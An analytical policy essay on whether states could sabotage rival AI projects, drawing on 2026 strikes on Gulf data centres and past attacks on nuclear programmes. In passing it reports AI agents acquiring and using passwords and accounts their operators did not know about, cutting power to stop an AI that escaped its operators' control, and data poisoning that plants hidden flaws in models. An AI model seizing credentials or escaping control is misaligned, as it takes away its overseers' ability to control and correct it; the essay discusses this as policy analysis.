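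AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. The UAE has three zones, and the attack knocked out two of them. This backup failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once, according to Christian's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026). Zones in a region are typically within about 100 kilometres of each other, according to Centrum.cz, which is a short distance for a drone.

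About 60 AWS services were down on the first day, 404 Media reported. Two days later AWS had fully restored three services, but more than a dozen others remained disrupted, according to Moho Amer's *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). At the end of April AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected the recovery to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). These counts probably don't measure quite the same thing, so they are a poor guide to the speed of repair.

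Bahrain fared worse. The war disrupted AWS services there twice in March, and an attack hit another zone in April, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026). That put the whole region out of action. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore Bahrain or one of the three UAE zones, although work on the other two UAE zones continued. It said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

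The effects of a single strike in peacetime might not last as long. AWS was trying to repair buildings during a war, with further attacks on Bahrain. The Strait of Hormuz was also still closed at the end of April, which Centrum.cz says made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to deliver. A state that wanted to keep a data center closed for a year might have to attack it more than once.

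Most AWS customers recovered much faster than the data centers did. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its services to another region overnight and announced the next day that they were working again. EnterpriseAM, a business news site, reported that Talabat, a food delivery company, and Sarwa, a trading app, were also back within days. EnterpriseAM itself had to move to a new region and restore missing data by hand. Customers who had copied their data could start again elsewhere, but AWS said it had exhausted every option for recovering the uncopied data left in Bahrain.

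Careem could move overnight because it needs relatively few of the many servers AWS has around the world. Few places have enough idle chips to take over the training of a leading AI model. So an AI project with no reserve of chips would be much harder to move, even if it had copied everything it needed.

### The threat to Stargate

Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt data center being built specifically for AI in Abu Dhabi with help from OpenAI and several other American companies. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that the site was a potential target, with a map of it and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The site's exact location was not public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

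Iran did not carry out the threat, perhaps partly because a ceasefire was in effect by the end of April. According to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive at a state-owned AI company said that work on the site "never stopped", and its first 200 megawatts were nearly finished by October. The executive had an incentive to sound confident, but other evidence supports this account. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that construction has generally continued on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf, despite much higher insurance costs. This was shortly after Iran's parliamentary speaker had threatened anyone who gave money, land or energy to AI companies he accused of helping Iran's enemies.

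The UAE seems to be responding by making its data centres harder to disable. Stargate UAE is the first part of a five-gigawatt campus, which officials originally planned to build on a single 26-square-kilometre site. According to Reuters' sources, officials will now probably spread most of it across the country and are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling, and some underground construction. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says only that the project is progressing as planned and it keeps the details under review.

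### Spare sites, backup power and copied models

Spreading chips across several sites reduces how many an attacker can destroy at once. If a project's chips are all on one site, a single successful attack could stop it, but if the developer divides them equally between eight sites, the same attack would destroy an eighth of them. The attacker would have to find all eight sites and hit them at about the same time, or the developer would have a chance to improve the defences of those that remained.

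Spreading a project across several sites is expensive, though. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) points out that every site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and that a divided cluster can lose performance. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and links between cities are slower than cables inside a building. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each group of chips work for longer between exchanges, but this may make training less efficient. More sites also need more staff and network connections, which give spies more ways to gain access.

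An AI project may keep running after a rival cuts off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) asks whether American authorities could cut the power to stop an AI that had escaped its operators' control. It describes two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Generators eventually need more fuel, so a long blackout could still stop the work. But an attack on a nearby power plant, one of the overt cyberattacks on MAIM's escalation ladder, would probably not disable a well-prepared site for long unless it also hit the backup power.

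The model is the easiest thing to protect, because a developer can copy its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, onto ordinary storage and keep them somewhere else. Developers also save copies during training. If an attack destroyed the data center, they would lose the chips and any training progress since the last copy, but they could resume from that copy once they had enough chips.

Sabotage becomes much harder once training is finished because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that can run a model are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the sites that could have trained it. A state that waited until its rival had a dangerous model might have to disable dozens of ordinary data centers. An intelligence recursion would still be somewhat vulnerable, because it would need enough chips to run many copies of the model and test the designs they produce. Sabotage is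 therefore most promising before or during training, when the attacker knows least about what the model will be able to do.

### Building underground

A state bidding for dominance might also bury its data centers, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground one against hypersonic missiles. They expect building underground to take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and to raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site while it was being built. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult.

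Hendrycks and colleagues do not show how they arrived at these figures. As a rough check, Stargate UAE is priced at $30 billion for one gigawatt. At that rate, five gigawatts would cost about $150 billion above ground, so several hundred billion is believable for an underground project of that size. It looks very high for a single gigawatt, because much of the cost of a data center is chips, which cost the same above ground or below. It is hard to tell how much of the expense comes from digging without knowing what size of project they have in mind.

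The Emirati plans are the closest thing to a practical test of the claimed three- to fivefold delay. Officials are considering underground buildings for part of the campus, and chambers inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data. Underground data centers are clearly possible, since the United States, China and several European countries already have them in old mines, bunkers or caves. But Reuters could not determine how much the Emirati changes would add to the cost or the schedule, so the claimed delay remains untested.

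A state could get some of the benefit of burying an AI project by burying only part of it. Any underground data center has to get rid of its heat and bring in power, so some of its equipment will probably stay near the surface. An attack on that equipment could stop the work for weeks or months, but the chips, which may be the hardest part to replace, would survive. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that burial does not stop hackers or treacherous employees.

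### Better hackers on both sides

AI models have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so an attacker should need fewer experts and less time to search a rival's systems. Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents have already acquired and used passwords and accounts that their operators didn't know about. A developer that gives such agents wide access to its own network may give foreign spies another way in.

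But a developer can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws in its own software first. It can also have AI watch the network for intruders day and night. A state that found a way into its rival's data center last year therefore cannot count on that route still being open. Power and cooling controls may remain vulnerable longer, because operators are reluctant to interrupt them for updates.

The balance between attack and defence is a particular problem for MAIM because the state with the most reason to sabotage a project is the one that has fallen behind, and its target probably has better AI to defend itself with. The weaker state might still succeed, since it needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. But if the gap grew large enough, cyberattacks could stop working when the trailing state most wanted them, leaving it to choose between accepting the rival's lead and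 using missiles.

Even a successful cyberattack may delay a project only briefly. If hackers corrupted a model during training, the developer could go back to an earlier copy once it noticed. It would lose the time between the tampering and the discovery, so a subtle fault could delay it more than an obvious one. Covert sabotage is attractive for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues liken it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that targeted Iran's nuclear programme.

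Poisoned training data might be one such subtle fault. Help Net Security reports research finding that corrupting a language model takes roughly the same number of poisoned samples however large the training set is, and calls this a low-cost method of sabotage. But a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave in certain circumstances doesn't necessarily make it much less capable or stop its developers from building another.

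### How long would recovery take?

A simple calculation shows what determines the length of the delay after a physical attack. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real country. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 AI chips and an attack destroys 400,000 of them, along with the site where its main AI project was running. That is somewhat less than Project Rainier's capacity, so one very large site could hold that many. The state needs 12 months to rebuild the site, and it can collect new chips in the meantime. The time to full recovery is therefore the longer of the two:

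delay = the larger of (chips to replace ÷ new chips per month) and (months to rebuild the site)

If the state can get 20,000 new chips a month, replacing all 400,000 takes 20 months, eight months longer than the 12 needed to rebuild the building. At 100,000 a month, replacing the chips takes only four months, so the rebuild sets the delay. Above about 33,000 a month, getting chips faster doesn't shorten the delay unless the state has somewhere else to put them.

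The state still has 600,000 chips, which it was using for other things, and it can move some of them to the project. The table shows the effect.

| Chips moved from other uses | New chips per month | Months to replace the rest | Delay to the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 20 | 20 months |
| None | 100,000 | 4 | 12 months |
| 200,000, installed at the rebuilt site | 20,000 | 10 | 12 months |
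| 400,000, used in the buildings where they already are | Any | 0 | Time to reorganise the work |

Moving 200,000 chips cuts the delay from 20 months to 12, at which point the building becomes the bottleneck. In the last row, the project avoids the rebuild by taking over chips that already have power and cooling. It might be running again within weeks or months, although it would lose some efficiency if the chips were in many different places or better suited to running models than to training them. Only 200,000 chips would remain for the country's other uses of AI, such as chatbots and medical research. A government determined to finish the project might well accept that.

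The project could start working again at a reduced scale before the last chip arrived, which this calculation doesn't count. It also leaves out spare chips kept in a warehouse, which would have the same effect as moving chips from other uses without taking anything away from other users. Finally, it assumes a single attack, but the attacker could return and delay the project again, as AWS found in Bahrain.

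A year's delay could still be enough to reverse the American lead in AI, since IFP estimates that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind the American ones. This assumes that the attacker can keep its own data centers running, which it could hardly count on if its rival retaliated.

### Replacing chips at home

Export controls make sabotage more effective while a rival imports its chips, because the supplier can refuse to replace the chips that an attack destroyed. The rival is then left with its stockpile, its own factories and whatever it can smuggle. In the example, an embargo that cut the supply from 100,000 chips a month to 20,000 would lengthen the delay from 12 months to 20. Export controls and sabotage both depend on chips being hard to replace.

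A country that makes its own chips could replace those destroyed in an attack. Self-sufficiency would therefore weaken sabotage as well as end export leverage, which is a serious problem for any plan to replace export controls with threats of sabotage. An attack would still cause some delay, because the country would have to rebuild the site, and its chip factories could not speed that up much. But after a certain point, attacks would destroy buildings faster than they reduced the rival's computing capacity.

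China may not be far from the point where rebuilding, rather than chip supply, would limit its recovery from a loss of this size. The Council on Foreign Relations' generous assumption of two million Huawei chips in 2026 comes to about 167,000 a month. If each does about half the work of an H100, that equals roughly 83,000 H100s a month, well above the 33,000 at which rebuilding becomes the bottleneck. The true number is probably lower, and Beijing would have to take the chips from customers who are already waiting for them. Still, buildings could become China's main constraint well before it was self-sufficient in chips.

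The attacker could respond by also attacking the chip factories, which Hendrycks and colleagues already list among the places where insiders might carry out covert sabotage. If an attack cut the country's output from 100,000 chips a month to 20,000, the delay in the example would again rise from 12 months to 20. The effect could last, because Chinese factories produce finished chips slowly. If an attack destroyed China's foreign lithography machines, the suppliers could refuse to replace them, and export controls would matter again.

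However, attacking a chip factory would not affect chips that are already running, so by itself it would let a dangerous project continue for months. It would prolong the damage from an attack on a data center. It would also hurt many people outside the project, because advanced chip factories supply phones and other products too.

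## What did sabotage and air strikes do to nuclear programmes?

Nobody has yet attacked a data center to stop a dangerous AI project, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes. Since 1981 Israel, and later the United States, have sabotaged or bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. The attacks usually destroyed their targets, but only Syria seems to have given up its programme after a single attack. American officials spent several years considering an attack on China's nuclear programme and decided against it.

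Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* points out that attacks like these are relatively rare. Governments also tend to pick targets they expect to destroy. The cases therefore can't provide a reliable success rate, but they show how governments responded to losing an expensive project.

### The raid on Osirak

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which countries usually make by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

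Israel tried to sabotage Iraq's nuclear programme before bombing it. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse and damaged two reactor cores meant for Iraq, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. They may also have murdered three engineers working for the programme. The project continued. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in under two minutes, before it had begun operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate.

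Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's bomb by as much as 15 years. Reiter, a political scientist writing in 2005, thinks it caused no substantial delay. Part of the disagreement is about how much plutonium the reactor could have made, and the estimates Reiter collected vary enormously. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about five kilograms.

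| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi programme | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | Under 3 months |

The last column comes from simple division and assumes that nobody would have stopped Iraq, though Reiter thinks somebody would have. French technicians were always on site, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited every two to four weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used up suspicious amounts of fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off.

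Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq had already kept IAEA inspectors out for several months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid. But some French technicians stayed throughout, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Reiter's argument is fairly convincing for the 1980s but weaker for later years, because Iraq had agreed to admit the French technicians only until 1989.

### Did the raid stop Iraq's bomb?

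Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a smaller, tenfold increase. Iraq remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of Osirak while the secret work continued elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories, and to give them walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure standing.

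Tamsett makes the best case that the raid worked. France declined to rebuild the reactor, so Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which was harder. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more. Jafar expected Iraq to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Iraq therefore had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991.

Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists still hadn't worked out how to build the bomb itself. They probably wouldn't have had one by 1991 even with plenty of plutonium. If so, Iraq's lack of a bomb by then is little evidence that the raid worked.

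It also matters whether Saddam had committed to a bomb before 1981, and witnesses disagree about this. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote that Saddam ordered one in December 1979. But Saddam's son-in-law called Hamza a professional liar, and a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza came to think he exaggerated. Imad Khadduri, another scientist from the programme, says weapons work began only after the raid, which Reiter considered an overstatement.

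*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used several new Iraqi sources and came closer to Khadduri's version. It found that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. Despite the programme's gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later. The raid destroyed a possible source of plutonium, but it also seems to have turned an ambition into a serious project. The Gulf War and the inspections and sanctions that followed finally ended that project.

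### Syria and Stuxnet

Israel's next air strike on a reactor was more successful. On 6 September 2007, its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American intelligence officials said in 2008 that the building had contained a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared the site, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

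Syria did not retaliate, and there is no good evidence that it tried to rebuild. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018, which probably made it easier for the Syrian government not to respond. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because civil war broke out in Syria in 2011 and could have ended the project anyway.

The Stuxnet worm is the closest precedent for a cyberattack on an AI project. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It infected the equipment that controlled centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and changed their speed until some broke. Meanwhile, it showed the operators normal readings.

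Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington used IAEA inspection data to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration thought the sabotage had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, disagreed. She pointed out in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had kept growing, and suggested that the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could fix.

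The lower estimates seem more plausible, since Iran had spare centrifuges and soon replaced the broken ones. However, Stuxnet did not lead to a war, as Iran did not respond with military force. Many analysts do regard later Iranian cyberattacks on American banks as retaliation.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites again, this time from the air, between 13 and 24 June 2025. The United States bombed Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except a new one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

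Estimates of the delay differed from the start. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a setback of a few months in an early assessment that leaked within days. In July the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, thought Iran could have some centrifuges running again within months. Grossi and the Pentagon's spokesman could both have been right, because restarting a few centrifuges is much easier than restoring a whole industry.

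A year later the centrifuges were apparently still idle. Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* reported that both Iran and the IAEA said enrichment had ceased, but blue News' *IAEA* (2026) reported the same month that the IAEA could not check. Even if enrichment did stop, this doesn't prove that the higher damage estimates were correct, because Iran may have been able to restart but chosen not to for fear of more bombing.

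The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities again during the war that began in February 2026, eight months after the strikes of 2025. Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as one of the main reasons for the war, according to AP's *Iran’s highly enriched uranium likely is still at the Isfahan site* (2026). He apparently did not think the earlier strikes had achieved enough.

Iran's uranium may well have survived both wars. Before the first attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. AP reports that the IAEA believes about 200 kilograms of it are in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images from 9 June 2025, four days before the first strikes, show a truck taking 18 containers into a tunnel there.

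Iran had also declared the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that month, and IAEA inspectors were due to visit on the day the attack began. Neither war seems to have damaged it. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

The strikes also led to much less outside monitoring of the programme. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Iran accepted new inspection procedures in September but cancelled the agreement in November. A year later inspectors could still visit only the Bushehr power plant. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, in Hürriyet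 Daily News, reports that the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. This uncertainty is not evidence of a secret bomb, but it is greater than before the strikes, when inspectors could measure the stockpile.

### Why the United States did not attack China

In the early 1960s the United States considered stopping China, a much larger rival than Iraq or Iran, from testing a nuclear weapon. One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the worst event of the decade. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to trace these deliberations under Kennedy and Johnson.

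In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Taiwan, but doubted that 300 to 500 men could fly to a nuclear site so far inland without being shot down. In December the American military chiefs drew up a bombing plan, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack as well.

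Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished a detailed study of the options in April 1964. He thought an attack would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. Johnson had already argued that China would be cautious even with a bomb, so he did not think the danger justified these risks.

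He also warned, correctly, that the United States might not know where all the targets were. American analysts assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium, and thought the reactor was at Baotou. China actually used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Even Johnson believed that this plant was unfinished, but it had been producing suitable uranium since January. If commandos had destroyed only Baotou, China would still have had the uranium for its bomb.

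On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China's nuclear test happen rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone, and Johnson agreed that day. He was campaigning for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War. His administration approached the Soviet Union once more, without success, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. The administration settled for watching the programme and trying to slow it with trade controls.

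Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack on China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good. They knew with hindsight that China remained cautious, which nobody could be sure of in 1964.

"Superintelligence Strategy" cites these discussions as a precedent for MAIM, but their outcome is awkward for that argument. The United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority over China, which had no bomb yet, and still did not attack. MAIM's supporters could reply that a rival's superintelligence would be far more dangerous than a few Chinese bombs. But a government would have to believe this before it attacked, and in 1964 the officials who thought the danger tolerable won the argument.

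### Which lessons apply to AI?

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies attacked their nuclear programmes. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, senior American officials no longer thought an attack on its programme was viable unless China committed a major act of aggression first. The Soviet Union threatened Chinese nuclear sites during border fighting in 1969 but did not attack. None of these cases shows what would happen if the United States or China bombed one of the other's data centers.

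The effect of an attack also depended heavily on whether the country relied on foreign suppliers. Israel destroyed Osirak in two minutes, but the loss became permanent because France would not replace the reactor. Syria depended on North Korea in much the same way. The Soviet Union ended its nuclear assistance to China without delivering the key components of a promised plutonium complex, but China still tested a bomb a few years later. Iran could replace the centrifuges Stuxnet broke because it made its own. A country that has become self-sufficient in chips would be more like China or Iran than like Iraq in 1981, so the most successful strikes are a poor guide to what sabotage could do once export leverage is gone.

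A nuclear programme depends on a few specialised reactors and enrichment plants, whereas an AI project can move to other data centers. Iran had to hide its uranium in tunnels, and somebody could still find, remove or dilute it. Rivals would struggle to prove that every copy of an AI developer's model was gone.

Attackers often knew their nuclear targets well. Foreign technicians worked at Osirak, and IAEA inspectors had visited Natanz and Fordo for years. Syria had not declared its reactor, though, so Israel had to find it through espionage. Large data centers are visible, but no international inspectors go inside them, so an attacker would know much less about what it was destroying. Analysts can badly misunderstand a programme even while photographing its buildings, as the mistake about Baotou shows.

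Leading AI powers might find it harder to respond as Iraq did. Saddam could multiply his nuclear workforce more than seventeen times because it started small. The leading AI powers already spend so much on data centers that they couldn't expand nearly as much, but they could still put more of the work under military control and hide it better. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes may halt a programme for a time but make the danger worse when the target already has advanced capabilities, as a leading AI power would.

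### Is Iran a good model for MAIM?

In September 2025, three months after the first strikes, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They don't expect MAIM to hold forever. It only has to delay destabilising AI projects for some years, until countries can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

Iran's case is good evidence that a determined state will attack a project it fears, more than once. If enrichment has stopped since June 2025, the attackers have also gained more than a year. But MAIM is supposed to work mainly through the threat of sabotage, and the evidence that threats work is weaker. Israel and the United States had threatened Iran's programme for many years, and Iran still built up a stockpile of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. It stopped short of making a bomb, perhaps partly because of those threats, but this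 did not satisfy its enemies, who went to war twice.

Iran's experience slightly supports the idea that fear of sabotage leads countries to accept inspections. In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, and Grossi said inspections were certain to follow. But in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that on 19 November the United States and three European governments were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling". Inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

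## Would the threat be believed, and would it make a rival stop?

A threat of sabotage fails if the rival doesn't believe it, or believes it and carries on anyway. Iran kept enriching uranium through years of threats, and it is hard to say whether it doubted them or believed them and carried on. With AI, threats of milder action such as covert sabotage are the easiest to believe, but the sabotage would probably only slow a project down. A threat to bomb another nuclear power's data centers is much harder to believe. Even a government that believed it might carry on, unless it expected to be safer if it stopped.

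### When would an attack be worth the risk?

A government will presumably carry out its threat only if it expects to gain more than it risks. A simple condition expresses this:

s·p·L > e·W + K

The left side is the loss the government can expect to avoid by attacking. L is how bad it would be for the rival to dominate, p is the chance the rival would do so if nobody interfered, and s is the chance the attack would prevent it. The right side is the loss the government can expect from attacking. W is how bad a war would be, e is the chance the attack would start one, and K covers all other losses, such as reduced trade or the exposure of secret ways into the rival's networks.

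Suppose the government thinks war and domination by its rival would be equally bad, and scores each at 100. It estimates that the rival has a 30 per cent chance of dominating and that an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working, and it scores the attack's other downsides at 2. The attack then reduces the expected harm from domination by 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15. If the attack carries a 10 per cent chance of war, its expected downsides total 10 + 2 = 12, so it is worth making. If the chance of war is 20 per cent, they total 22, which is more than the harm the attack is expected to prevent.

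In this example, the attack stops being worthwhile if the chance of war is above 13 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of a war that precisely, so two well-informed officials could reach opposite conclusions, and the rival would have to guess which of them would win the argument. The result is just as sensitive to the other numbers. If the government thought a war would be three times as bad as domination, the attack would cause an expected loss of 32 even at a 10 per cent chance of war. If it thought the rival had only a one in five chance of dominating, the attack would prevent an expected loss of 10 and cause one of 12.

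Covert sabotage passes the test more easily. It might have only a 10 per cent chance of preventing domination, but if the chance of war were 1 per cent and the other losses came to 1, it would prevent an expected loss of 3 and cause an expected loss of 2. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that if an attack is cheap, there is little reason not to try it even when it will probably fail. A rival should therefore find a threat of hacking quite believable, but it should also expect to survive most of the attacks.

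### How much do Beijing and Moscow fear American AI?

The condition depends on what a government believes about its rival's AI, and that belief may be wrong. Most of the debate about MAIM assumes that the United States is ahead and that China would be the one making threats. In that case, China would have to think it fairly likely that American superintelligence would leave China at Washington's mercy.

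*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, gives some reasons why the threat might fail. China could keep up by stealing the American model, even if its own AI industry had fallen behind. It could also protect its nuclear weapons well enough to survive an AI-enabled first strike. A commenter on the article who defends MAIM replies that stealing a model is itself a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That stretches the term a long way, since the American project would still be running.

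James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would let anyone dominate a nuclear power. He argues that a country with well-protected nuclear weapons would still be extremely hard to conquer and could answer any serious coercive threat by raising the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, sabotage would prevent a smaller loss than MAIM's supporters think. His argument also applies to threats of sabotage, since a nuclear power that can resist coercion by a rival armed with AGI can presumably also resist a rival that threatens to bomb its data centers.

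Chinese officials do not seem to expect sudden defeat. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports agree that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans build it first, then copy the technology and use it better. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories and would have little reason to destroy them.

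All of these are American accounts of Chinese thinking. The hostile Global Times article is a Chinese source, but it gives little evidence about whether China itself would ever threaten sabotage. MAIM depends on China fearing American superintelligence enough to risk a war over it, and if the American accounts are right, China does not yet fear it that much. That could change quickly if American AI started improving much faster, but China might then have little time to make its threats understood.

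Delaney thinks Russia may have a stronger motive than China, because it has no other way to compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models. Both views are inferences from Russia's position, not evidence of what Russian officials think, but they point to a weakness in treating MAIM as a bargain between the United States and China. Even if those two countries reached an understanding, a third nuclear power with less to lose from a slowdown might still want to interfere.

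### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, and argue that MAIM does not clearly meet any of them.

| Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable act to respond to | AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond |
| The victim can see the missiles coming | A state could hide a project, or hide how dangerous its AI is |
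| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The victim can still retaliate after the first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an attack by advanced AI |
| Retaliation is almost certain to get through | Sabotage might fail, or the developer might rebuild |
| Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | AI might escape its developer's control |
| Both sides understand all of this | Few governments think in these terms yet |

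They regard the fourth, fifth and sixth rows as open questions and the rest as clear failures.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or attribution, since a state would act before it had suffered any attack. This answers the fourth row well. On attribution, the two sides are partly discussing different things. Wildeford and Delaney worry about a state not knowing who used AI against it, while Hendrycks and Khoja mean a developer not knowing who sabotaged its project. In the second case, poor attribution probably makes the threat more believable, because a victim that can't identify the saboteur will find it hard to retaliate. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden.

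The reply doesn't help with the fifth row. Sabotage that works by denial has to succeed, so a government that doubts its own saboteurs can't threaten anyone with much conviction. Mutual understanding matters at least as much to MAIM as to nuclear deterrence. Detecting a dangerous project in time is a separate problem, and probably the hardest.

### Believable threats may be too small

The United States can try to deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China hacked an American data center to stop an AI project, it would run some risk of nuclear war, and a missile strike would be riskier still. Chinese leaders might accept the chance of American domination rather than take those risks.

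Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy to support MAIM. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid, which suggests that a vague threat can deter. But if this policy has deterred attacks on the grid, it should also deter China from shutting down the power plants that supply American data centers, which weakens the threat that MAIM needs.

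Mazarr, a RAND researcher who criticised MAIM with Rehman, thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A single project may depend on far fewer sites, but its developer could move the work elsewhere. An attacker that wanted more than a short delay would therefore have to keep adding targets, and each one would make the attack look more like the start of a war.

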